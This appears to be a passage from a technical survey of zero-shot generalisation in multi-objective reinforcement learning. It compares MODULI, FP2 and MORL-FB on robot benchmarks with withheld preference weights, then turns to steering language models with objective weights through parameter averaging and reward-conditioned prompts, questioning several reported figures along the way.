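The hypervolumes on expert data already separate the two tests. Units differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | MORvS(P): complete | MORvS(P): Shattered | MORvS(P): Narrow | MODULI: complete | MODULI: Shattered | MODULI: Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.36 | 6.38 | 6.06 | 6.39 | 6.39 | 6.36 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.78 | 5.73 | 5.46 | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.76 |
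| Hopper | 2.02 | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.09 | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| Swimmer | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.10 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.21 |
| Walker2d | 5.14 | 5.14 | 4.85 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.10 |
| Hopper-3obj | 3.42 | 3.28 | 3.32 | 3.57 | 3.43 | 3.37 |

On HalfCheetah, MORvS(P) loses about 1% of its hypervolume to the gaps in Shattered and 5.5% to the missing ends in Narrow, while MODULI loses 0.2% and 0.5%. The pattern is much the same for the other two-objective robots, except that on Hopper the two methods lose similar shares to Narrow's missing ends. Even MORvS(P), the older method, loses almost nothing on Shattered, and on Ant and Hopper it does slightly better with 30% of the data removed. On Hopper-3obj, however, both methods lose about 4% on Shattered.

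Hypervolume understates the difficulty of the gaps, because an agent that misses a short stretch of the front loses little hypervolume. Return deviation, which covers only the missing weights, shows a larger difference. On Walker2d, MORvS(P) has the same hypervolume with and without gaps, but its return deviation inside the gaps is 0.65, compared with 0.15 for MODULI (in thousands). On Hopper, the figures are 1.10 and 0.22.

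MODULI has the lower deviation on all twelve Shattered datasets, six expert and six amateur, but on only eight of the twelve Narrow ones. Its advantage is therefore less consistent for extrapolation than for interpolation.

Behaviour cloning fares worst. Yuan and colleagues plot each method's returns at missing weights, and on Walker2d with gaps, BC(P)'s returns are extremely low and don't match the requested trade-offs. When the ends are missing, its hypervolume on Walker2d is only 1.88 million, half of its 3.74 million on complete data, and varies widely between seeds. Only part of this is a failure to generalise, because BC(P) controls Walker2d poorly even when it has every weight, falling well short of the experts' 5.21 million. It copes well with gaps on HalfCheetah, where its hypervolume rises from 5.54 million to 5.66 million.

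In the same plots, MODULI partly fills the gaps on Walker2d. On the amateur Hopper data, which leaves out the ends of the preference range, it extends the front slightly on both sides.

### Where MODULI does worse

MODULI fails most clearly on the expert Hopper data with both ends removed, mentioned earlier, where its return deviation is 2.42, compared with 1.37 for MORvS(P). This is surprising because Hopper has the narrowest weight range of the five two-objective robots, and no missing weight is more than about 0.037 from the data. Evidently, a small change in weights doesn't guarantee a small change in returns. One possible reason is that a hopper can fall over, so a slightly wrong plan can make it lose most of an episode.

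Data quality doesn't explain the failure either. MODULI's deviation on the same test is 1.33 with amateur data, well below the deviation with expert data, even though the targets are the experts' returns in both cases.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a version of the planner guided only by a classifier. On Hopper-Narrow it has the lowest deviation of all, 1.11, but its hypervolume is 1.95 against MODULI's 2.04. That result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because this version's hypervolumes on Narrow and Shattered are identical to two decimals for five of the six tasks, which is unlikely for agents trained on different data.

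The formula for these deviations averages squared distances, but the reported numbers look like plain distances. On the amateur Hopper data without the ends, BC(P) has a deviation of 5,220. If that were a squared distance, its returns would typically be only about 72 from the experts'. That is a small gap for a robot whose returns run into the thousands, yet the plot shows a collapse. If the numbers are plain distances, MODULI misses the experts' returns by about 2,400 on Hopper-Narrow, which is a large error, and by 170 on HalfCheetah-Narrow, which is a modest one.

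### FP2: training in three stages

In FP2, which has no slider, Yang and colleagues rely on the choice of training data at each stage and on a penalty that keeps behaviour at neighbouring weights distinct.

The network generates short sequences of states and actions by rectified flow, a relative of diffusion. In training, the program mixes a recorded sequence x with random noise z,

z_t = t x + (1 − t) z,

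for a random t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to data, x − z. To generate a plan, it starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps. It receives the weights, a target return scaled by MODULI's neighbourhood method, and a short text such as "strongly prioritize speed over energy efficiency". Fixed templates produce the text from the weights, so it adds no information. Removing it changes little except on Hopper-3obj.

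Training has three stages:

1. Pre-training uses the 70% of trajectories that remain after the removal, good and bad alike.
2. Mid-training uses only the best of those. The program finds the undominated trajectories, sets them aside, finds the undominated ones among the rest, and keeps both groups. On the complete expert data's 50,000-trajectory scale this is a tiny selection, with 264 trajectories for Ant and 432 for Hopper.
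3. Post-training uses a few trajectories from the withheld region itself or from a new robot.

Only the first two stages test zero-shot generalisation. After the third, the withheld weights are no longer unseen.

The penalty compares two distances for each training example. One is the network's prediction error, d_error. The other, d_neighbour, is the distance between its prediction for this example and its prediction for the example with the nearest weights in the batch. The penalty is

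max(0, d_error − λ d_neighbour),

where λ is a positive constant. It disappears once the two predictions differ by enough relative to the error, so it discourages the network from treating neighbouring weights alike. D³PO's penalty has a similar purpose, but it compares behaviour under two weights in the same state. FP2's two examples also contain different movements and different noise, so their predictions can differ even if the network ignores the weights. Removing the penalty from pre-training still lowered hypervolume on all six tasks with gaps, from 3.80 to 3.33 on Hopper-3obj but by at most 3% on the others.

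Yang and colleagues also replaced rectified flow with an ordinary diffusion model and kept the training stages. After mid-training, the two versions scored almost the same, at 2.08 each on Hopper and 5.22 against 5.21 on Walker2d. They conclude that the staged training matters more than the type of generator, which seems right.

Their description of the data split is ambiguous. An appendix describes the 70% as a random selection, which would leave no gaps. Elsewhere they adopt the Shattered and Narrow configurations and refer to held-out regions, so "randomly" is probably a slip.

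### FP2 on the withheld weights alone

Yang and colleagues scored FP2 separately on the withheld 30%, before and after 1,000 steps of post-training on good trajectories from that region. The results before post-training are zero-shot. Higher alignment scores are better.

| Task | Shattered: hypervolume before | Shattered: hypervolume after | Shattered: alignment before | Narrow: hypervolume before | Narrow: hypervolume after | Narrow: alignment before |
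|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.70 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.40 | 5.65 | 0.94 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.69 | 5.73 | 0.98 | 5.47 | 5.54 | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 1.95 | 1.89 | 0.54 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Walker2d | 4.87 | 5.05 | 0.99 | 2.46 | 3.93 | 0.94 |
| Swimmer | 3.03 | 3.09 | 0.99 | 2.41 | 2.91 | 0.92 |
| Hopper-3obj | 3.63 | 3.66 | 0.97 | 2.42 | 2.55 | 0.99 |

Inside the gaps, training on the missing region raises hypervolume by less than 4%, and lowers it on Hopper, so FP2 already performed nearly as well without that data. Beyond the ends, the extra training helps more, raising hypervolume by 60% on Walker2d and 21% on Swimmer, although the Swimmer figure varies a lot between seeds. On the other four tasks the gain is about 1% to 5%.

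On Walker2d, this shortfall doesn't show up in a score over the whole weight range. FP2's overall hypervolume on Narrow is 5.22 million, the same as with complete data. Hypervolume can miss the shortfall because the ends of a front may add little to the total area. FP2's alignment of 0.94 at the missing ends doesn't reveal it either, because alignment doesn't measure the size of the agent's returns. FP2 seems to strike roughly the right balance between speed and energy, but its returns are far lower than they could be.

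Yang and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch for 1,000 steps on the withheld region. They emphasise that zero-shot FP2 beats this baseline on all six tasks when the preference range has gaps. FP2 doesn't always win when the ends of the range are missing. The baseline then reaches 3.65 million on Walker2d, against FP2's 2.46 million, and is slightly ahead on Swimmer. However, its alignment scores on these tasks are much lower than FP2's, at 0.33 and 0.31, which means it follows the preference weights poorly.

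### The drop in alignment on Hopper

On Hopper with gaps, mid-training raised FP2's hypervolume over the whole weight range from 2.01 to 2.08, while alignment fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The hypervolume gain is within the spread of 0.11 between pre-training seeds, so it may be noise. The fall in alignment is far larger than its spread of 0.01. A poor choice of checkpoint is also unlikely to explain the fall, because Yang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on hypervolume and alignment together. The amateur data show the same pattern, with alignment falling from 0.92 to 0.59.

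Ant's alignment improves even though it has fewer mid-training trajectories than Hopper, so the small number of Hopper trajectories may not explain why Hopper's alignment fails to improve when the preference range has gaps. When the ends of the range are missing instead, Hopper's alignment improves from 0.90 to 0.96.

The gaps alone cannot account for FP2's low alignment score of 0.56 on Hopper. With complete expert data, it scores 0.99. If 30% of the test weights fall in the gaps and the agent scored 0 on every one of them, the average would still be about 0.69, so alignment must also have fallen at weights that were in the training data. The separate score for the gaps, 0.54, is almost the same as the overall score. The drop affects the whole range, so the low score is weak evidence of a failure to interpolate.

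The measure itself may be part of the problem. On Hopper, MODULI's alignment is also much worse with gaps (0.43) than with the ends missing (0.92), but its return deviation is much better with gaps. The harder test for MODULI on this robot therefore differs between the two measures, though they also cover different test weights and come from different training runs.

### Two sets of figures for MODULI

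Yang and colleagues reran MODULI instead of relying only on the published results, partly because Yuan and colleagues had not measured alignment. Some of the new figures are noticeably different. With the ends missing, the rerun's hypervolume is lower than the original on Hopper-3obj (3.15 compared with 3.37) and Ant (6.18 compared with 6.36), but slightly higher on Hopper (2.07 compared with 2.04).

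FP2 has a higher hypervolume than the MODULI rerun on 11 of the 12 expert datasets with missing weights, and a higher one than the original MODULI figures on ten. The counts differ because FP2's 6.24 on Ant-Narrow beats the rerun but not the original. FP2 has a large lead on Hopper-3obj in both comparisons, with 3.81 against 3.15 or 3.37. Most of its other leads are smaller than the 0.18 difference between the original and rerun MODULI results on Ant. Both of those results have a spread of 0.01 or less across three seeds, so the spread between seeds greatly understates how much a result can change when another group repeats the experiment.

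## Training on a handful of weights and adding objectives at test time: MORL-FB

The Shattered and Narrow datasets keep 70% of the recorded trajectories, but Chen and colleagues give their agent, MORL-FB, much less to learn from. They train it on as few as three weight vectors and test it on the whole simplex. In another experiment, they test it on objectives that it never trained on. MORL-FB builds on reward-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent first learns how its environment works and only later receives a reward to maximise.

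### Two networks and a latent vector

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) say in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that such an agent should be able to solve any task in its environment immediately after the reward-free phase, with no more learning or planning. Multi-objective learning with weighted sums is less demanding, because the reward at test time is always a mixture of rewards known in advance.

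MORL-FB adapts the forward-backward method, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). The method starts from where a policy goes instead of what it earns. Let M^π(s, a, s′, a′) be the expected number of times that the agent will take action a′ in state s′, discounting later visits, if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The value of the policy under any reward r is then

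Q_r^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′, a′) r(s′, a′),

summed over all s′ and a′. M^π doesn't depend on the reward, so an agent that knows M^π can evaluate the policy for any reward.

M^π is far too large to store, so two neural networks approximate it. The forward network f summarises where the agent will go, and the backward network b summarises how an agent can get to a given state. (The literature writes them as F and B, but B is already the name of a policy in the three-policy example.) Each network outputs a list of numbers of the same length, and training aims for

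f(s, a, z) · b(s′, a′) ≈ M^{π_z}(s, a, s′, a′) / ρ(s′, a′).

Here ρ measures how common a pair of state and action is in the stored data. The latent vector z is another list of the same length, and each z selects a policy π_z. Putting this approximation into the formula for the value gives

Q_r^{π_z}(s, a) ≈ f(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = E_ρ[b(s′, a′) r(s′, a′)].

To compute z_r, the program multiplies the backward features of each stored transition by its reward and takes the average. The agent then follows the policy for z = z_r:

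π_z(s) = argmax_a f(s, a, z) · z.

If the networks are exact, f · z_r is the value of taking an action and then following the policy. The policy always picks the action with the highest value, so no single change of action can improve it, and it is therefore optimal.

Successor features also describe a policy's future separately from the reward, but someone has to choose the features. In the forward-backward method, the backward network learns them.

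The networks learn from one-step updates, much as in Q-learning. For each update, the program draws a random latent vector and takes a stored transition. It estimates the visits that follow as the current one plus the discounted visits predicted from the next state. The update doesn't use rewards, but every latent vector stands for some reward, and training has to draw latent vectors from some distribution. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore classes the method as only "pseudo reward-free". A new request can still be unseen if its latent vector is unlike those used to train the forward network.

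### Why the latent vector is linear in the weights

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of objectives, w · r = w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ. As with successor features, the weights can move outside the average:

z_w = E[b × (w · r)] = w₁E[b r₁] + … + wₘE[b rₘ] = w₁h₁ + … + wₘhₘ.

Here hᵢ = E[b rᵢ] is the latent vector for objective i alone. Three stored transitions are enough for an example:

| Transition | Backward features | Speed reward | Energy reward |
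|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The average is [(6, 0) + (0, 0) + (3, 3)]/3 = (3, 1) for speed and (1, 4) for energy. At equal weights, the latent vector is halfway between them, at (2, 2.5). Averaging with the weighted rewards 3, 4.5 and 3 gives the same vector.

Once MORL-FB has one latent vector per objective, it can encode any weights exactly as a vector z_w, without a learned step that might introduce errors. This doesn't guarantee generalisation, because the network must still respond well to a z_w it hasn't seen in training. An ordinary weight-conditioned network has the same difficulty, since it also receives new weights exactly, and z_w is just those weights in other coordinates.

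In the three-policy example, the latent vector moves at a constant speed along a straight line as w rises from 0 to 1, but the best policy changes abruptly at 1/3 and 2/3. Nothing in the latent vector marks these abrupt changes, so the forward network has to produce them. If the network has trained only near the ends of the line, it may not have learned the future that C leads to.

The latent vector gives all rewards a common format, so a third objective adds another term, w₃h₃, without changing the length of the network's input. But h₃ will usually lie outside the plane that contains h₁ and h₂, so the forward network has to extrapolate unless training also covered such directions.

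An added objective can also have no effect on the agent's behaviour. Suppose a quietness objective gives rewards of 3, 3 and −3 on the three transitions above. Its latent vector is [(3, 0) + (0, 3) + (−3, −3)]/3 = (0, 0), so the agent ignores quietness whatever weight the user gives it. More generally, Touati and Ollivier state that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with the backward features as zero. Using more features reduces this problem.

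In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact representation needs at least as many latent dimensions as the environment has state-action pairs. With fewer, the estimated value of the best policy can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. This matters less for weighted sums of known objectives, because a few features are enough if they are the objectives themselves. The risk is greater for objectives added later.

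Touati and Ollivier also bound how much return the policy loses when the networks are imperfect. If, from every starting point, f · b is within ε of its target on average over the stored data, the loss is at most 3ε r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward. At γ = 0.99 the target averages 100, so an average error of 1% (ε = 1) allows a loss of 300 r_max. This is uninformative, because the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200 r_max. The bound becomes useful when the error is around 0.01%, which allows a loss of 3 r_max. The error must also be that small at the latent vector for the new reward, so the bound assumes that the forward network has generalised.

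Training may not get that close. The policy depends on the forward network, and the forward network is trained to describe that policy, so a change in either one changes the other's training target. Zheng and colleagues could not show by the usual argument that this loop converges. When they removed the loop by learning the representation for one fixed policy, errors in small demonstration tasks fell by a factor of about 100,000, and zero-shot performance over ten control domains rose by 24% on average.

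### What Chen and colleagues added

Chen and colleagues first tried the forward-backward method unchanged, using the weighted reward as the test-time reward, but it did badly on most of their tasks. They suspected that the latent vectors it draws from a normal distribution were mostly unrelated to the objectives anyone would ask for. In a space of up to 300 dimensions, the vectors for all weightings of two objectives lie on a plane, and random draws almost never land near it.

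MORL-FB therefore chooses its latent vectors by preference-guided exploration:

1. For a short warm-up period, the agent acts on random latent vectors as before.
2. After that, the program draws a weight vector w for each iteration and a batch of transitions from the replay buffer, the store of past experience.
3. It averages b × (w · r) over the batch and rescales the result to a fixed length. Rescaling is harmless in principle, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.
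4. The agent explores with the resulting policy. Updates to the networks use latent vectors made in the same way.

The batch is a sample, so the latent vector differs slightly from the exact one, as Chen and colleagues intend. A batch average amounts to using a reward that is zero except on the sampled transitions, and using many such rewards trains the forward network on latent vectors slightly off the plane. They regard these rewards as auxiliary tasks that help the network learn the policies it needs.

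The other addition is the auxiliary Q loss, which compares the value estimate f · z with the weighted reward the agent received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The original method has a similar loss, but it has to reconstruct the reward from the latent vector because it trains without observed rewards. MORL-FB records the reward for every training objective, so its training is no longer reward-free, and only objectives added later have rewards that were not used in training.

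On Ant, the full agent had an expected utility of 3,930, and four ablations each lowered it sharply. It fell to 1,450 without preference-guided exploration, 1,270 with the reconstructed reward in the Q loss, and 1,370 without the reward-free update. Removing the Q loss altogether gave −1,530 and a hypervolume of zero. On a simulated humanoid, removing preference-guided exploration cut expected utility from 813 to 238, but hypervolume rose slightly, from 17.5 to 17.8 million. That agent could apparently still produce a good range of return vectors, but not at the weights they suited.

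### Results with the whole simplex

The baseline for the few-weights test is how well the methods perform when training weights come from the whole weight space. Q-Pensieve is a weight-conditioned method that reuses snapshots of its earlier value estimates. PD-MORL, which favours returns that point in the same direction as the weights, is tested here without its interpolator. Each agent trained for 3 million steps, and the figures are expected utilities averaged over five seeds.

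| Task (number of objectives) | Unmodified forward-backward | PD-MORL | Q-Pensieve | MORL-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (2) | 1,260 | 3,170 | 6,850 | 7,690 |
| Walker2d (2) | 290 | 1,700 | 1,660 | 1,870 |
| Hopper (3) | 10 | 1,290 | 1,820 | 2,360 |
| Ant (3) | 10 | 1,290 | 1,810 | 3,430 |
| Humanoid (2) | 244 | −5 | 451 | 813 |
| Humanoid (5) | 550 | 380 | 120 | 1,110 |

The unmodified method is close to useless on Hopper and Ant, but it beats both PD-MORL and Q-Pensieve on the five-objective humanoid. On a different benchmark, Touati and colleagues had reached 85% of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with it, given a good set of stored experience. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent had to collect its own experience, which probably explains part of the gap.

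MORL-FB has the highest mean score in this table on every task except Walker2d, where GPI-LS scores 1,920 and MORL-FB scores 1,870. Chen and colleagues also report the average over the lowest-scoring tenth of the test weights, which helps show whether a method with a good mean does badly on some weights. By this measure, MORL-FB scores 7,124 on HalfCheetah and 2,304 on Walker2d. The Walker2d figure is higher than the 1,870 mean over all weights. The lowest tenth of a set of scores cannot have a higher average than the whole set, so the two Walker2d figures must come from different runs or evaluations.

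### Training on three or four weight vectors

To test generalisation, Chen and colleagues trained only on the single-objective weight vectors and the equal-weight vector. For three objectives, their project page lists these as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). They still drew the test weights from the whole simplex. Hypervolumes below are in units of 100 billion for Hopper and Ant, and 10 million for Humanoid.

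| Task | Method | Utility: whole simplex | Utility: few weights | Hypervolume: whole simplex | Hypervolume: few weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3) | PD-MORL | 1,290 | 1,050 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Hopper (3) | Q-Pensieve | 1,820 | 1,720 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Hopper (3) | MORL-FB | 2,360 | 2,260 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Ant (3) | PD-MORL | 1,290 | 1,690 | 2.42 | 2.18 |
| Ant (3) | Q-Pensieve | 1,810 | 490 | 2.61 | 0.51 |
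| Ant (3) | MORL-FB | 3,430 | 3,110 | 4.18 | 3.17 |
| Humanoid (2) | PD-MORL | −5 | −4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Humanoid (2) | Q-Pensieve | 451 | 451 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Humanoid (2) | MORL-FB | 813 | 819 | 1.75 | 1.83 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that, when trained on few weights, PD-MORL and Q-Pensieve decline notably on all the paper's measures, while MORL-FB barely declines. The Hopper results mostly support this. PD-MORL loses about a third of its hypervolume and Q-Pensieve loses 30%, while MORL-FB loses no hypervolume and only 4% of its utility. After training on few weights, MORL-FB also has the highest utility on every task by a wide margin.

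The results on the other two robots fit the description less well. On Ant, Q-Pensieve collapses, but PD-MORL's utility rises by 31%. MORL-FB loses 9% of its utility there and 24% of its hypervolume, which is too much to call minimal. The share of weights at which PD-MORL does at least as well as MORL-FB (its episodic dominance) rises from 0.11 to 0.22, and Q-Pensieve's rises from 0.14 to 0.26. On Humanoid, PD-MORL already fails when trained on the whole simplex, so its performance could hardly fall further. Q-Pensieve's averages are identical to three digits in both conditions, which is odd for agents trained separately.

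PD-MORL also ran without its interpolator, the component that should help it most here. The interpolator learns which direction of returns corresponds to weights between a few key ones, a task very similar to this test. Chen and colleagues left it out because its pre-training needs a lot of additional data. That is a fair reason when comparing data efficiency, but the omission weakens the comparison of generalisation. When PD-MORL trains on weights from the whole simplex, the interpolator raises its utility on Ant from 1,290 to 3,590, slightly above MORL-FB, and on Hopper from 1,290 to 2,260. Chen and colleagues don't report results for PD-MORL with the interpolator when it trains on only a few weights.

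### How hard the few-weights test is

The training set includes every corner of the simplex, so all the test weights count as interpolation, but they are far from the training weights. With three objectives, for example, the weight vector (2/3, 1/3, 0) is a third of the triangle's side from the nearest training weight. Weights in the gaps of the Shattered data are much closer to the training weights.

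Including equal weights makes the task easier. In the three-policy example, the agent would train at w = 0, 0.5 and 1, where the best policies are B, C and A respectively. It would practise every policy it needs and only have to work out where to switch between them. Training at the corners alone would have tested whether the agent can find a compromise it had never practised.

Ant needs more than three policies, but an agent that lacks some of them may lose little utility. The objectives are speed along the x-axis, speed along the y-axis and saving energy. Suppose energy has no weight and the robot can run equally fast in every direction. The best direction then varies continuously with the weights. An agent that can run only along x, along y and diagonally is never more than 22.5 degrees from the best direction, so it loses at most 8% of its utility. But its front covers 36% less area than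 the full quarter circle.

MORL-FB's losses on Ant show the same pattern, with a small drop in utility and a larger one in hypervolume. A small drop in average utility therefore cannot rule out that the agent only reuses the behaviours from its four training weights. The match doesn't prove that it does, because the calculation ignores energy and the real robot's gaits. A better baseline would be four specialists, one for each training weight, with the best of them chosen at every test weight. If MORL-FB beat that baseline, it would have found new behaviours between the training weights.

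It is also unclear which part of MORL-FB makes it generalise. Chen and colleagues attribute its generalisation to separating knowledge of the environment from knowledge of the rewards. This is plausible because the reward-free update trains the forward network on futures that no training weight favours. However, the ablations on Ant and Humanoid compare agents trained on the whole simplex, where generalisation matters less. Repeating the ablations with four training weights would test the explanation.

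### Adding objectives to Hopper

To test added objectives, Chen and colleagues trained MORL-FB on a two-objective Hopper task, with forward speed and control cost (the effort of the robot's actions) as the objectives. They then ran the same networks on a three-objective version that adds jump height and a four-objective version that also adds upward speed. Their two-objective task differs from the standard one in MO-Gymnasium, a widely used set of multi-objective tasks. The two-objective version of MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper* has speed and height as its objectives and includes the control cost in both.

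| Version | Method | Expected utility | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objectives | Unmodified forward-backward | 20 | 4.0 billion |
| Three objectives | MORL-FB | 1,770 | 78.1 billion |
| Four objectives | Unmodified forward-backward | 60 | 0.5 trillion |
| Four objectives | MORL-FB | 1,590 | 77.8 trillion |

The unmodified method is a poor baseline for measuring transfer, because it scores only 10 on three-objective Hopper even when it trains there. MORL-FB trained directly on all three objectives is a more useful baseline, with a utility of 2,360 and a hypervolume of 115 billion. The agent that never trained on height reaches 75% of that utility and 68% of that hypervolume. Its utility nearly matches the 1,820 that Q-Pensieve reached with direct training, which is a strong result. There is no directly trained agent to compare with the four-objective figures.

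### What zero-shot requires

This test is zero-shot in the sense that the networks get no further training. But the agent still needs a latent vector for jump height, which is an average of backward features multiplied by height rewards. Someone has to supply the height reward for each transition in that average.

The program can read jump height from stored states, so for that reward Chen and colleagues are right to say on their project page that computing the latent vector requires no additional samples at test time. If the new reward depends on noise and no one recorded it, the agent has to return to the environment to measure it. Touati and Ollivier say that when a reward is available only by observing it, the exploration policy has to run again for a while. They also suggest training a model of the reward on some observations and using its predictions. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement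 Learning* (2025) likewise computes the latent vector from a few samples whose rewards are known. A "zero-shot" method therefore needs no retraining, but it may still require collecting data.

### Why jump height is an easy addition

Height and vertical speed are also convenient objectives because the agent already observes them. In Gymnasium, the library that supplies the underlying robot, each observation includes the height and vertical velocity of the hopper's torso. The backward network can therefore learn features that track both before either is used as a reward. It could not learn to track a quantity that can't be inferred from the observations.

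Even an objective that does leave a trace can be harder to add if it depends on actions. Chen and colleagues mostly use a backward network that receives only the state. A reward for gentle movements would then enter the latent vector as the average gentleness of past actions in each state, which doesn't distinguish a gentle action from a rough one. In their tests, a version that also receives the action did slightly better on several tasks.

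The new objectives are also compatible with the old ones. A one-legged robot has to hop to move forward, so an agent trained for speed gains height anyway. It also has to stay upright, because a fall ends the episode and stops it earning reward on any objective. Standard Hopper gives a bonus for staying upright, and in MO-Gymnasium, weights of 1 on forward speed and 0 on jump height reproduce the standard reward. The bonus must therefore be part of the speed objective, and an agent trained on speed has already learned to stay upright.

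The four-objective test may be easier still. Its hypervolume is 996 times that of the three-objective version. If every policy on the front earned about 1,000 for upward speed, adding this objective would multiply the hypervolume by about that much. There would then be almost no trade-off, and an agent could ignore the objective without losing anything. The hypervolumes alone don't establish this, because the two tests use different weights and may have produced different policies.

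A control would show how much the agent gains from the new latent vector. It would drop the height term, leaving a mixture of the speed and cost vectors, and still score the agent on all three objectives. If utility stayed near 1,770, the agent would be earning the height reward as a by-product of its old behaviour. A harder test would add an objective that conflicts with the old ones, such as hopping backwards or keeping the torso low.

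Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exploration is another limit. They expect MORL-FB to need better exploration in complex environments and where rewards are rare, and they trace the weakness to the forward-backward method itself. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) proposes collecting data where the agent's value estimates are most uncertain, and reports that this takes fewer samples than other ways of exploring. Preference-guided exploration instead sends the agent to states that earn high reward under the training objectives, which is why it learns those objectives so much faster. A robot that has explored for speed and energy may never have gone near its charging dock. If the owner later wants it to dock quietly, the stored transitions contain no docking to average over, so the latent vector cannot represent the request.

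## Language models steered by objective weights

A chatbot developer faces much the same problem as the robot's owner. Some users want thorough answers, some want caution and some want jokes, and the developer doesn't know in advance how much of each the next user will want. Several methods now let the user set this balance at run time, and most of them closely resemble methods for robots.

### How a language model becomes a multi-objective agent

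A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The reward arrives only when the reply is complete.

A language model's reward comes from a reward model, a separate network that scores a reply to a given prompt. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of replies that people have compared, so that the preferred reply gets the higher score. With one reward model each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, every reply has a return vector with three entries, which the user's weights combine into one number. Developers usually also subtract a penalty from this number when the language model's text drifts too far from what it would have written before this training.

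The direct approach is to train a separate model for every weight vector. Lee and colleagues needed 102 hours of GPU time to do this for eleven vectors, so researchers have looked for ways to cover the range of weights with less computation.

### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one model per objective:

1. They start from a single pre-trained model and fine-tune one copy on each reward, which gives a set of specialists.
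2. For a user with weights w, they average the specialists' parameters, θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ. They can also try several mixing proportions on sample prompts and keep the best.
3. The averaged network answers the user without further training.

TORA averages its specialists' predictions, whereas this method averages the networks' parameters. The usual explanation for why this can produce a working model, also given in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), is that copies fine-tuned from the same starting point stay in the same low-loss region, so models on the straight line between them also have low loss. Rame and colleagues note that parameter averaging fails for networks trained from scratch.

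There are two hypotheses about the model made by averaging the specialists' weights. The weaker one is that the averaged model earns at least the average of the specialists' returns on every objective. If the specialists earn A = (10, 1) and B = (1, 10), an equal mixture would earn at least (5.5, 5.5), which a user could also get on average by choosing between the specialists with a coin toss. The stronger hypothesis is that the mixtures cover the whole Pareto front, including C = (7, 7).

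Training uses only the corners of the simplex, where one objective has all the weight, so every combination of objectives is new to the averaged model. This is a harder test of interpolation than training at the corners and at equal weights. Rame and colleagues ran it on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which summarised news articles and Reddit posts. One reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. On both datasets, the averaged models scored above the straight line between the specialists, which were each trained on one objective, so they did better than choosing between the specialists at random. They also came close to models trained separately for each weighting. The area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for the separately trained ones on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit.

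The stronger hypothesis can still fail in very simple cases. Suppose that a model has two parameters, x and y, and that the rewards are

R₁ = −4(1 − x)² − (1 − y)² and R₂ = −x² − 4y².

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (0, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores −1.25 on both rewards, better than the −2.5 expected from choosing one specialist by coin toss. But the best model for equal weights is at (0.8, 0.2), which scores −0.8 on both. No weighted average of the specialists can reach that point, because it isn't on the line between them. Rame and colleagues bound this kind of loss for quadratic rewards, but give no general guarantee for real networks.

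*Bone Soups* (2025) addresses this problem by training each model on a mixture of the rewards before averaging the models. In the two-parameter example, models trained at weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) end up with parameters near (0.90, 0.37) and (0.63, 0.10). Their average is about (0.77, 0.23), which earns −0.81 on each reward, so averaging loses almost nothing.

The drawback is that users who care about only one objective now lie outside the range of the trained models. Reaching weights of (1, 0) from these two models takes mixing proportions of 1.75 and −0.75. If the original models are at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the proportions become 3 and −2. This may explain why the front collapsed when Lee and colleagues tried the 0.6 setting, although they report that the original paper recommends it. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025)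 reports a similar problem with a generator of adversarial test scenarios, which quickly became unstable when the mixing proportions were outside 0 to 1. Adding multiples of the learned parameter changes worked much better.

Even an ordinary average of two models can lose some of an ability that both have. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes mixtures of a base model and a version fine-tuned to judge generated images. The mixtures judged images better than linear interpolation between the two models' scores would predict, but their general visual understanding was worse than predicted, especially when the fine-tuned model's share was small.

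### Writing the desired scores into the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, a different group from the Yangs behind envelope Q-learning and FP2, use a single model and no reinforcement learning. Their method, RiC, works as follows:

1. Reward models score the replies in a dataset.
2. The program writes each reply's scores into its prompt and trains the model to reproduce the reply. The model thus learns what a reply with those scores looks like.
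3. The model writes new replies, and the program continues training on the ones that score well.
4. At run time, a formula turns the user's weights into target scores, and these go into the prompt.

Yang and colleagues report that this takes about 10% of the GPU time of a reinforcement-learning baseline.

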